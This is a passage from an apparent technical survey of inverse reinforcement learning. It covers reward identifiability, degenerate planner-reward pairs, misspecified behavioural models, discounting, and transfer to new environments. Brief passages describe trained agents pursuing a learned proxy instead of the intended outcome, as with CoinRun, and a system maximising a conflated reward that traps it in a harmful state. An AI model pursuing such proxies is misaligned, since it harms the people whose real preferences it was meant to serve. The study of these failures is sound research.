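If the third door was open, this one trip favours a reward of 0 over a reward of 10 by about 4,700 to 1. An observer who initially thought 10 was a thousand times as likely as 0 would then favour 0 by 4.7 to 1. The expert's trip changes the odds because the expert knew what was in the third room, whereas the log of a robot that was still learning left them unchanged. If the expert has never looked inside, its choice can reveal only what it expects to find.

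Avoidance reveals much less about how bad a room is. The same trip favours −10 over 0 by only 1.27 to 1. The evidence accumulates, because an expert with β = 1 would enter a room worth 0 on about one trip in five. After twenty trips, all to the other rooms, the odds have moved by a factor of more than 100 towards −10. But it would take about 57,000 such trips to favour −20 over −10 by 2 to 1, since the expert would hardly ever enter the room in either case. Unlimited data would eventually distinguish these values if the expert is Boltzmann-rational. An expert who always acts optimally would never enter a room worth 0, −10 or −20, so its behaviour would be the same for all three.

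If the door was locked, the expert could choose between only two rooms, and the probability of going right was e/(e + 1) = 0.731 whatever the third room contained, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Cao and colleagues point out more generally that an observer cannot identify the reward of an inaccessible state, because they get no information about actions there.

The observer therefore needs to know which options the expert had. Suppose the observer thinks the door was equally likely to be locked or open, whatever the room holds. One trip to the right favours a reward of 0 over 10 by only 1.8 to 1. After ten trips that all avoid the third room, the ratio falls to about 1.1 to 1. An expert would probably have entered an open room worth 0 at least once in ten trips, so never entering it suggests that the door was locked, in which case the room could contain anything.

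### Rewards off the optimal path

An expert who always acts optimally may never visit large parts of an environment that it could easily reach. Skalse and colleagues find that rewards in those parts can vary "greatly, but not arbitrarily". Any action could be the best one in a state the expert never visits. But the rewards must still make the expert's actions the best ones in the states it does visit, and they can't make it worthwhile to leave those states for the unvisited ones.

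Suppose the third door leads to an anteroom, and the only way on from there is into a vault. The expert always goes to the right-hand room, for a reward of 1. Let *x* be the reward for entering the anteroom and *y* the reward for then entering the vault. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expert's choice requires

x + 0.9y < 1.

This permits a reward of 1,000 in the vault, as long as the reward for entering the anteroom is below −899. The observer can conclude that the trip as a whole is not worth making, but not that the vault is empty. If the observer could assume that the reward for entering the anteroom is not negative, they would learn much more, since *y* would have to be less than about 1.11.

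If the vault had several exits leading to further rooms, those rooms could have any rewards, as long as *x* was low enough to offset the best route through them. The same would be true if the expert could reach the vault from many of its usual states, except that every way in would need a low enough reward. Skalse and colleagues say that the rewards on the way out of the visited region have to "compensate" for the rewards beyond it. A log of rewards from the same trips would not impose even this restriction, unless whoever chose the trips already knew the rewards.

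### Shaping and never-visited pairs

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine shaping and unvisited situations in one theorem, which also covers continuous states and actions. Their expert is soft-optimal and acts for a fixed number of steps. Rewards depend on the state and action, and may change from one step to the next. The theorem describes when adding some function *h* to the reward leaves the probability of every possible trajectory the same. This happens exactly when *h* is the sum of two parts:

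- a potential-shaping term, whose potential may also change over time;
- a term that is 0 except on state-action pairs that the expert visits with probability zero.

In one direction of the proof, the shaping term adds the same constant to every policy's expected total and the other term adds nothing, so the best policy still produces the same trajectories. For the other direction, suppose the trajectories have the same probabilities under both rewards. The expert must then choose actions with the same probabilities in every state it reaches. Its policy depends on the reward plus the value of what follows, minus the value of the present state. For the policy to stay the same, any change in the reward must cancel the change in those values, and the change in values serves as the potential.

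"Visits with probability zero" is a stricter condition than "does not appear in the log". A soft-optimal expert takes every available action with positive probability, so in a finite environment the only state-action pairs it visits with probability zero are those it cannot reach. The third room meets this condition if its door is bricked up. If the door is just unattractive, the expert will sometimes go through it, and a long enough record will eventually reveal the room's reward relative to the others.

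For rewards that are weighted sums of features, the theorem also identifies which combinations of weights the expert's behaviour can't reveal. Like recorded rewards, behaviour can't separate the value of a coin from the value of its location if the two always go together. Behaviour also can't reveal a feature's weight if the expert has no control over the feature's total. Suppose a delivery robot makes ten deliveries per shift whichever route it takes. Its choice of routes may show how much it values short distances or quiet streets, but not how much it values a delivery.

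Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that these undetermined combinations are the same whatever the true weights are, so someone who knows the environment and the features could identify the combinations before watching the expert. For the combinations that do affect behaviour, the squared error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where *n* is the number of trajectories. Ten times as many demonstrations reduce this error to about a tenth, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about the value of a delivery.

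## Can preferences be inferred from people who are not rational?

An observer who knows exactly how an expert chooses can infer the expert's rewards from those choices, except for ambiguities such as potential shaping. But nobody knows exactly how people choose. People forget things, give in to temptation and act on false beliefs, and an observer who ignores this will conclude that they wanted whatever resulted from their actions.

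### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study an observer who has to infer the behavioural model along with the reward. They call the unknown model a planner. A planner *p* is a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so a person with that planner and that reward follows the policy

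π = p(R).

The planner p contains everything that comes between what people want and what they do, including skill, bias and weakness of will. A planner and a reward function R form a pair (p, R), which is compatible with someone's behaviour if applying p to R gives that behaviour.

In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has to call or fold. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead to the same call when each is paired with a different way of judging Bob's hand.

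We could probably find out what Alice wants by watching her in other games, such as one where she knows Bob's cards. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that even knowing what a person would do in every situation is not enough to determine their reward function. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner returns the observed behaviour whatever reward function it is given. Someone who always goes right might want to go left but have a planner that goes right regardless.

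In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of a reward function is now a sum over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p).

The observer can't infer the person's preferences without first deciding how probable each planner is. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because the planner can return the observed behaviour in all of them.

### How bad could a wrong guess be?

Suppose a system has to act on the person's behalf, and the person's reward function could be any function with values between −1 and 1. For any such function R, the regret of the system's policy is the highest possible value under R minus the policy's own value. If the true reward is −R instead, the worst policy under R becomes the best, and the regret is the policy's value under R minus the lowest possible value under R. The two regrets add up to the difference between the highest and lowest values, so at least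 one of them is half that difference or more.

Choosing the R with the largest gap shows that, for any policy, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret any policy could have. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues. In the three-room building, the largest possible regret is 2. A system that always goes right could have this regret, since the right-hand room might be worth −1 and another room 1. Choosing a door at random reduces the worst-case regret to 4/3, and no policy can do better.

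This is a worst case over every conceivable reward, so it doesn't show how likely a large mistake is, and we need a prior to judge that.

### Three bad explanations of always going right

Suppose a person would get a reward of 0 from the left room, 1 from the right room and 10 from the third room, but wrongly believes the third door is locked and so always goes right. The sensible explanation combines a reward function with those three values and a planner that picks the best room the person believes is open. A system that inferred both would tell the person that the third door is unlocked.

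Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other pairs that fit any behaviour at all. They call these pairs degenerate. For the person who always goes right, they are:

| Pair | Reward | Planner | What a system maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Goes right whatever the reward is | Anything, since all outcomes are equally good |
| Greedy | 1 for going right, 0 for other actions | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Make sure the person keeps going right |
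| Anti-greedy | −1 for going right, 0 for other actions | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Stop the person from going right |

Under the indifferent pair, the person acts from habit and wants nothing. Under the greedy pair, they are perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do. Under the anti-greedy pair, they always do what they least want to do. None of the three would lead a system to mention the third room.

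### Why simplicity does not exclude them

A simplicity prior barely penalises these strange explanations, because Armstrong and Mindermann prove in their Proposition 7 that they take little more space to describe than the simplest explanation. Suppose the shortest pair compatible with a person's behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe. Applying its planner to its reward produces the person's policy, and a few more instructions turn that policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent pair, the instructions are "return this policy whatever the reward". For the greedy pair, they are "give 1 for doing what this policy does and 0 for anything else, then take the highest". If these instructions never need more than 20 bits, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,020 bits, and the 20-bit limit stays the same however complicated the person is.

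Proposition 8 compares the sensible pair, (*p*, R), with its reversal, (−*p*, −R). The planner −*p* flips the sign of whatever reward it receives and then does what *p* would do. The two changes of sign cancel, so −*p* applied to −R gives the same behaviour as *p* applied to R. Adding two minus signs turns a program for either pair into a program for the other, so the shortest program for one cannot be much longer than the shortest for the other. For the person in the hall, the reversed rewards are 0, −1 and −10, and the reversed planner looks for the door with the lowest reward among those it believes are open. A system that maximised the reversed reward would send the person to the left room.

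Both propositions assume a reasonable description language, which Armstrong and Mindermann define as one where these conversions take few bits. A contrived language could encode the sensible pair as the single symbol "0" and give every other pair an extremely long description, but its designer would already have to know which pair was sensible.

Pairs of similar length need not be equally probable. If each minus sign adds 3 bits, the reversed pair is 6 bits longer than the original, which makes the original 64 times as probable. Observing behaviour will never change those odds, so a learner that averaged over only these two pairs would still pursue the original reward. But in a language that describes people as minimising a loss, the reversed pair might be the shorter one.

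Armstrong and Mindermann also consider priors that penalise slow programs as well as long ones. The indifferent pair runs as fast as the policy itself, so the speed penalty doesn't count against it. The greedy pair would be slower if its planner had to check every action against the policy to find the one with the highest reward, but a planner that can read the reward's program can find the policy inside it and run that policy once. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it should still allow mixtures, such as a person who is indifferent in some states and greedy in the rest.

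### What remains a conjecture

The propositions show that bad explanations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, and they give three arguments for this.

Human irrationality takes a lot of detail to describe. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of the planner would have to give the size of this effect for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

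They also argue that behaviour does not contain all of these details. Judgements about what counts as a mistake differ between cultures and between people in the same culture. Even one person may give different answers if the questions come in a different order. Choosing one sensible pair therefore adds information that is not in the policy. Lastly, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour, without success.

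In NIPS's published reviews of an earlier draft (2018), one reviewer objected that the paper had not justified its key assumption about complexity, but found the authors' later explanation convincing. The same reviewer saw little new in the regret bound and considered the result about simplicity the main contribution. Another complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on humans.

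### Would the argument also defeat physics?

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe with laws and initial conditions, and this split also has degenerate versions. In one, the universe begins as an empty void, and a single law lists everything that happens afterwards. In the other, the initial conditions contain the whole history, and the laws do nothing. Both versions are nearly as short as the shortest explanation, for the same reason as the degenerate planners. If the degenerate planners prevent Occam's razor from identifying preferences, these versions should prevent it from identifying the laws of physics, and few people would accept that.

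Kokotajlo also pointed out a gap in the case for the conjecture. The sensible pair could be extremely complicated and still be the simplest way to generate the person's behaviour. In that case, the shortest program for "always return this policy" would contain the sensible planner and reward, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer than the sensible one. Arguments that human values are complex don't rule this out, because the behaviour is complex too. Kokotajlo suspected, however, that the sensible pair isn't the simplest.

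Armstrong replied that a physicist with unlimited data and computing power could predict everything and have nothing left to work out, whereas someone who could predict everything people do would still have to decide which parts of their behaviour express what they want. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes the same contrast using a theory in which tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity prescribes. No observation could refute this theory, but it hardly matters whether we use it or general relativity, because their predictions are identical. Two accounts of someone's preferences can also make identical predictions, but a system will act differently depending on which one it uses. One commenter gives the example of a person who drinks coffee and has never taken heroin. Drinking coffee may be the mistake, because the person would really like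 to cut down, or avoiding heroin may be the mistake, because the person would want more after trying it.

Armstrong's other reply was that the sensible pair contains more information than the degenerate pairs. It implies how far the person falls short of their own goals in every situation, while the degenerate pairs imply only that the person never falls short, or always does so by the same amount. Armstrong argued that the sensible pair must be longer because it has to produce both the behaviour and this detailed record of mistakes. Kokotajlo answered that this assumes the conclusion, since the record of mistakes adds no length if the simplest way to generate the behaviour goes through the sensible pair. Armstrong accepted that there might be a simple way to get the mistakes from the behaviour, but thought that the failure to find one was evidence against it.

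They also disagreed about counterfactuals. Kokotajlo argued that physicists, too, need the right split between laws and initial conditions to answer questions such as what would have happened if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet. If the only law is a list of everything that happens, changing the initial conditions changes nothing, and the answer is that the codes would have done no harm. One commenter agreed that a degenerate split would fail here, but expected physics to work by simple laws that hold for any starting point. That commenter would be "astonished" if people really had a reward in their heads driving their behaviour. Another noted that experiments let physicists try out conditions that had been hypothetical.

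A third commenter identified what seems to be the most important difference. The laws of physics apply at every moment, so history contains many examples of the same laws acting on different conditions, but an observer of a person sees only one planner applied to one reward. Paying the person to go left wouldn't provide a second example, because it changes only their circumstances, and the complete policy already includes what they would do if paid.

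Kokotajlo's objections don't affect the theorem that any reward fits any behaviour, the regret bound, or either proposition. The conjecture remains open, and without it we can't conclude that a simplicity prior would reject the sensible explanation. But even if the sensible pair is the shortest, Proposition 7 limits its advantage. With the 20-bit limit used above, the odds in its favour over any one degenerate pair could be anywhere from even to about a million to one, depending on the description language. Observing more behaviour would not change these odds.

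### Can people just say what they want?

What people say is also behaviour, and a planner might produce it for any number of reasons. We don't take a dishonest politician's speeches, for example, as a record of what the politician wants. The same problem applies to statements that seem to separate a person's preferences from their mistakes, such as "I should be exercising instead of watching television".

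*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) extends the same problem to the whole literature of psychology. An algorithm without a concept of preference can learn from a paper about bias only that its author was the kind of person who would write it. Armstrong hopes that a few labelled examples, such as "this is a bias", might be enough for the algorithm to start treating such papers as information about preferences. But biases and preferences may be too entangled for a few examples to separate. Armstrong considers anchoring, for instance, formally very close to a taste. The algorithm might therefore classify the labelled examples correctly and be wrong everywhere else, however intelligent it was.

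Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for beliefs about preferences or rationality that can't be inferred from observation alone. People constantly judge what others want, and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions.

### How wrong can a behavioural model be?

In practice, researchers choose a simple behavioural model and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out what "close enough" means for an observer with unlimited data. Suppose the person's behaviour comes from a model *g*, but the observer assumes a model *f*. The observer will settle on some reward function R′ for which *f* predicts the behaviour that *g* produced from the true reward R, so that

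f(R′) = g(R).

The assumed model is robust to the error if R′ is always equivalent to R. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker standard requires R and R′ to have the same optimal policies. The stronger standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which they do exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, successor redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

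If *f* is good enough to identify the reward up to the chosen standard when it is correct, the condition for robustness is simple. The person must behave exactly as *f* would predict for a harmlessly altered version of their true reward. The consequences for the three standard models are:

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies correct | Errors that leave the whole ranking correct |
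|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong value of β |
| Entropy-regularised | Any, if the person acts as the model predicts for some reward with the same optimal policies | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

The Boltzmann-rational model can meet the weaker standard even when it misdescribes how a person chooses. Suppose the left, right and third rooms are worth 0, 1 and 0.9, and someone chooses the best room 90 percent of the time and each of the others 5 percent of the time. An observer who assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 will infer that the right-hand room is better than each of the others by log(0.9/0.05), or 2.89. The size of the gap is wrong, but the right-hand room is correctly ranked first. The observer will also wrongly conclude that the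 left and third rooms are equally good, which matters only if the right-hand room is unavailable.

### Small errors in the discount factor

A wrong β only rescales the rewards, but a wrong discount factor can change how they rank policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order. They show that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. The same is true of any error in the transition probabilities.

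The reason is that potential shaping can move very large amounts of reward between one step and the next. Suppose again that the third door leads through an anteroom to a vault. The right-hand room is worth 1, and the observer works out from the person's choices that the whole trip to the vault is worth 0. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.91, the rewards *x* for the anteroom and *y* for the vault must satisfy

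x + 0.91y = 0.

One solution is *x* = 910 and *y* = −1,000. But if the person's discount factor is really 0.9, these rewards would make the trip worth 910 − 900 = 10, which is ten times as much as the right-hand room. The observer would then recommend the vault to someone who prefers the right-hand room. Setting both rewards to 0 would have fitted the data equally well and avoided this mistake, but the data give the observer no reason to choose those values.

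If the observer could rule out rewards above 10 or below −10, the same error would change the value of the trip by at most 0.1, and the right-hand room would still be the better choice. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the set still contains the true reward. Estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so an error of 0.01 would be a good result.

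They also prove that, for any continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann-rational one, a small error in the observed policy can make the inferred reward badly wrong. This can happen when a person is nearly indifferent between two options. If β is 1 and the right-hand room of two is better by 0.001, the person goes right 50.025 percent of the time. If it is worse by 0.001, they go right 49.975 percent of the time. Confusing these cases reverses the ranking of the rooms, which counts as the maximum distance. But the person would lose only 0.001 from the mistake, so the theorem is less alarming than it first appears.

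These are all worst cases. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) discusses experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues that used a range of models from behavioural psychology. In those experiments, wrong models could lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. More accurate models may therefore be useful, even though no theorem guarantees that a nearly correct model is good enough.

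Economists face the same difficulty with beliefs. Rawat and Rust explain that choices depend on rewards, discounting and beliefs about what will happen next, and that behaviour can't reveal all three without further restrictions. A common restriction is rational expectations, the assumption that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Under this assumption, someone who wrongly believes that the third door is locked appears to dislike the third room. If the rewards are known instead, as when a tennis player only wants to win the game, the beliefs are easier to infer.

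### People who change their minds

Most work on IRL assumes a constant discount factor, which is known as exponential discounting. Experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. It gives a reward that arrives after *t* steps a weight of

1/(1 + kt),

where *k* is a positive number. Under this rule, preferences can change simply because time has passed. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never allows this.

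Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards has a reward of 30. Going home gives 0 and ends the episode. With *k* = 1, the full plan looks worthwhile at the start:

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1.

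Once the person has bought the membership, exercise is immediate and the benefits are one step away. Carrying on is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is now better.

How someone responds to this depends on their planner. A resolute person buys the membership and exercises as planned. A naive person buys it expecting to exercise, but then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never buys it. All three have the same reward function and the same discounting. An observer who assumed exponential discounting and optimal behaviour could not explain the naive person's behaviour with these rewards, and might conclude that the person finds paying for a gym membership rewarding in itself.

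Even if the observer knows how the person discounts and that they are a Boltzmann-rational version of the naive or sophisticated type, the behaviour determines the reward only up to an adapted form of potential shaping. This is enough to predict what the person will do in the same environment, but generally not to work out what would be best for them under exponential discounting.

If the person in the vault example discounts hyperbolically with *k* = 1, a reward one step away counts for half. The trip to the vault is then worth 0 whether the anteroom and vault rewards are −5 and 10 or both 0. In both cases, the person prefers the right-hand room, which is worth 1. With exponential discounting at 0.9, the trip is worth 4 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the best choice depends on which rewards are true.

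Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity arises for every reward function in nearly every environment whose episodes have a maximum length. The theorem's only exceptions are cases where the two kinds of discounting give the same weight to a reward one step away. Skalse and Abate do not ask which type of planner fits people best. A system also cannot determine from behaviour whether to act on the preferences a person had when buying the membership or those the same person had an hour later on the sofa.

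### People who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone discover what they like, such as a film viewer trying different genres. The observer sees the learner's choices but not the rewards, which only the learner sees. What the observer can infer depends on how the learner improves.

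If the learner's average regret per step shrinks towards zero, the observer can find out which action is best, even with no other restriction on how the learner chooses. It is enough to guess, at every step, that the learner's last action has a reward of 1 and all the others have 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there is only one state, someone who followed these guesses would have at most 1 more total regret than the learner.

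But the observer can't learn how good the other actions are. A learner who always takes the same action has no regret whether the other actions are worthless or just as good. No method can tell these cases apart, so the error in the estimated rewards may not shrink, no matter how long the observer watches.

The learner may instead be Boltzmann-rational with respect to their current estimates, with these estimates approaching the true rewards. The observer can then count the learner's choices and estimate the differences in reward as they would for an expert. Early mistakes distort the counts, but later choices gradually outweigh them. For example, suppose the right-hand room is better than the other two by 1, but for the first 100 visits the learner thinks all three are equally good. With β = 1, an observer who counts the first 1,000 choices will typically estimate the gap at about 0.90.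 After 10,000 choices, the estimate will be about 0.99.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove guarantees of this kind for tasks with many states, giving more weight to the states that the learner visits more often. The observer must know β, and can estimate the learner's values in a state only if the learner keeps trying every action there.

Neither model of learning covers someone who never discovers their mistake. The person who believes the third door is locked misses out on 9 units of reward every time they go right, so their average regret doesn't shrink, and their estimate of what is behind the door never improves.

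## When does the remaining ambiguity lead to bad decisions?

A system can use any reward function in the feasible set without loss if they all have the same optimal policy in the environment where it will act. In the three-room building, for example, a Boltzmann-rational expert makes the same choices whether the rooms are worth 0, 1 and 0 or 100, 101 and 100. The right-hand room is best in both cases, so a system that only has to choose a door doesn't need to know which values are correct.

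### A test for whether the data are sufficient

Skalse and colleagues turn this idea into a general test. They treat a source of data as a function *f*, which takes the true reward function and returns everything the source could ever reveal, such as an expert's policy. They treat a task as another function *g*, which takes a reward function and returns the answer the task needs, such as an optimal policy. The source is sufficient for the task if, for any two reward functions,

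f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

A source is sufficient for a task if all the reward functions it can't distinguish lead to the same answer. The expert's choices in the three-room building are sufficient for choosing a door, but not for deciding whether to pay 50 to enter the building. The choices fit rewards of 0, 1 and 0, for which the answer is no, but also rewards of 100, 101 and 100, for which it is yes.

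Most of the usual data sources, including the behaviour of all three standard types of expert, determine the reward function well enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment. Comparisons between recordings of behaviour are an exception if the person making them never makes a mistake. Suppose one door gives a certain reward of 1, and another gives either 0 or a larger prize with equal probability. The person always prefers the prize to the certain reward, and the certain reward to 0, whether the prize is 1.5 or 3. But the gamble is worth 0.75 on average in one case and 1.5 in the other, so the best door depends on the size of the prize. The comparisons would reveal that size if the person made more mistakes when the options were closer in value. For example, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 chooses a prize of 1.5 over the certain reward about 62 percent of the time, and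 a prize of 3 about 88 percent of the time.

A source that passes the test may still not protect a system that makes mistakes. If an expert who always acts optimally goes right, that shows the right-hand room is best, but the third room could still be worth 0 or −1,000. If the system opens the third door by accident on 5 percent of its trips, its regret is 0.05 if the room is worth 0 and about 50 if it is worth −1,000. Skalse and colleagues point out that practical algorithms often fail to find the best policy, so it may be wise to require data that determine the ranking of all policies, not just the best one.

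### When the environment changes

The test can also fail when the task is to act somewhere new. Suppose a door leads to either of two rooms with equal probability. The average reward is 1 whether both rooms are worth 1 or one is worth 100 and the other −98, so the expert behaves identically in both cases. Now suppose a system uses the inferred reward in a building where the door always leads to the same room. If that room is the one worth either 1 or 100, the system could value it at 100 when it is worth 1. If it is the other room, the system could avoid a reward of 1 because it expects a loss of 98, or enter expecting a reward of 1 and lose 98.

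Skalse and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.2 that this freedom has no limit for actions whose outcome probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one. Whatever average rewards we choose for these actions in the new environment, some reward function produces all of them and still fits the expert's behaviour in the old environment exactly.

The change in the environment can be very small. Suppose the door leads to the first room 51 percent of the time instead of 50. To make it worth 10 in the new building while keeping its average of 1 in the old one, the two rewards *x* and *y* must satisfy

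0.5x + 0.5y = 1 and 0.51x + 0.49y = 10.

The solution is *x* = 451 and *y* = −449. Two such equations always have a solution if the probabilities differ, and the same is true with more than two outcomes. A robot that learned its reward in a simulator could therefore make very bad decisions in a real building where the doors work almost as they did in the simulator.

Rewards of 451 and −449 are an odd explanation for a door worth 1. If the observer knows that all rewards lie between −10 and 10, the most extreme pair that averages 1 is 10 and −8, which makes the door worth 1.18 in the new building. A limit on rewards therefore makes small changes fairly harmless. It reduces the error less when the change is large, since a door that always leads to the first room could still be worth 10 instead of 1.

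The theorem needs rewards that depend on an action's outcome. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, successor redistribution is impossible, and going through the door earns 1 wherever it leads. This assumption helps only if it is true, and even then the problem remains if each room gives its reward one step later, as a reward for being there. If the expert has no other way into either room, its choices still depend only on the average of the two rooms' rewards, and potential shaping allows the same trade between them. More generally, according to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward inferred from a soft-optimal expert in one environment transfers only to environments with sufficiently similar dynamics, unless the observer also sees the expert act under sufficiently different dynamics.

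### Predicting an agent from its behaviour

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies how far a record of an AI system's past behaviour can help developers predict what it will do in a new environment. The observer sees what the agent did and, unlike in IRL, how good each outcome was, but does not see the agent's model of what causes what. The paper assumes that the agent is "grounded", meaning that it chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its model, and that the model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the old environment.

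In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. Patients' blood pressure is either on target or off target, and the AI's records look like this:

| Blood pressure | Share of patients | Do well on A | Do well on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| On target | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Off target | 60% | 33% | 33% |

The AI then treats patients who all take another drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure on target. Without that drug, 60 percent of them would be off target. These patients may differ from the others in fitness or habits, and nobody has seen how they respond to A or B once their blood pressure is on target. So B may be wrong for them, even though it seems the obvious choice because it worked for every earlier patient who was on target.

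Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both produce every number in the table. In the first, when the drug puts everyone on target, 20 percent of patients do well on A and 80 percent on B. In the second, 80 percent do well on A and 40 percent on B. An AI that had learned the second model would prescribe A. If the first model were true, only 20 percent of its patients would do well, compared with 80 percent on B, even though the model it had learned was correct about its old patients.

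Their Theorem 1 states when the observer can rule out a decision. It is easiest to follow when the AI knows nothing else about a patient. Let *p* be the share of patients who were already on target, and let *a* and *b* be the shares of those patients who do well on A and on B. The observer knows nothing about how the remaining patients will respond, so in the worst case for B none of them do well on it, and in the best case for A all of them do. The observer can rule out A exactly when B's worst case beats A's best case:

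p × b > p × a + (1 − p).

With the numbers in the table, the left side of the inequality is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the AI might prescribe A. If more than two thirds of patients had already been on target, with the same success rates, the inequality would hold and the observer could be sure of B. The full theorem adds terms for what the AI knows about each patient. Whenever the theorem's condition fails, some model fits the record and makes the AI prefer the decision in question.

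Often the observer knows less than this. Suppose the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but the observer doesn't know what the AI thinks the change is. Bellot and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that the observer then can't rule out any decision, whatever the old record contains. Some information about the new environment would help, such as how common each blood pressure reading is among the new patients, but in their example with older patients this wasn't enough to rule out either treatment.

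These results also assume that the AI is pursuing the recorded outcome. A trained agent may have learned a proxy instead, as the CoinRun agents did. If the observer can assume nothing about how the proxy relates to the recorded outcome, the record again excludes nothing. The record is much more informative if the observer can assume a partial link. For example, if the AI also counts as good at least 90 percent of the outcomes recorded as good, the most by which it might prefer A to B rises from 0.4 to 0.64, where 1 is the largest possible preference.

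Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour can't show whether an AI considers its decisions fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well had they belonged to another group. Like the other bounds, this one allows for every causal model that fits the record. An observer who already knows something about the causes can rule out many of these models and make better predictions.

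### Mistaking means for ends

A learned reward can lead to bad decisions even in the environment where it was learned, if the learner has the wrong behavioural model. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A good assistant would cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses this example to introduce the term "conflation". A learner conflates reward and value if it treats a state as rewarding in itself when people want that state because of what comes next.

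Their main example has three states, which we can picture as a base camp, a slope and a summit. A day at base camp gives a reward of 0, and the climber can set out only if the weather allows it, which happens with probability ε each day. A day on the slope gives a reward of −1, and the climber can then stay there or go on to the summit. A day at the summit gives a large reward M, and the climber must then return to base camp.

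Let ε be 0.01 and M be 101. The best policy is to keep going whenever possible. A full cycle then takes 102 days on average, with 100 at base camp, one on the slope and one at the summit. The total reward is 101 − 1 = 100, or about 0.98 per day.

| | Base camp | Slope | Summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 101 |
| Value, compared with base camp | 0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| 97% reward and 3% value | 0 | 1.97 | 101.0 |

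The slope is unpleasant but has a high value, because a climber who is already there has avoided a 100-day wait. In the last row, the learned reward includes a little of this value. Under that learned reward, staying on the slope forever earns 1.97 per day, while completing the cycle earns only (1.97 + 101)/102, or about 1.01. A system that maximises the learned reward will therefore stay on the slope, where the true reward is −1 every day, and no policy in this environment does worse.

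Theorem 1 shows that this happens with any fixed share of value in the mixture, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough. The extended version of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an exact condition for getting stuck. With the numbers above, a share of just over 2 percent is enough.

Potential shaping also rewards progress towards a goal, but it does not cause this problem, because the agent gets no further reward for staying on the slope. The conflated reward gives the agent credit for the slope again every day. Marklund and colleagues contrast the conflated reward with the advantage function, which measures how far each action falls short of the best one. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues found that using the exact advantage function as a reward preserves optimal policies, but agents that maximised an approximation of it did poorly in their experiments.

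### How people compare two recordings

A common way to learn a reward function is to show people pairs of short recordings and ask which they prefer. The standard behavioural model assumes that they judge each recording by the total reward in it. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argue that people also consider what will happen after the recording ends. If you want a robot to reach some treasure quickly, you may prefer two steps towards the treasure to one step away from it, although the two steps give less total reward. Someone comparing chess positions will similarly think about who is going to win.

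They therefore propose a model in which people judge a recording by its bootstrapped return:

total reward in the recording + value of the final state.

The value here is the person's own estimate of future reward, and it may be wrong.

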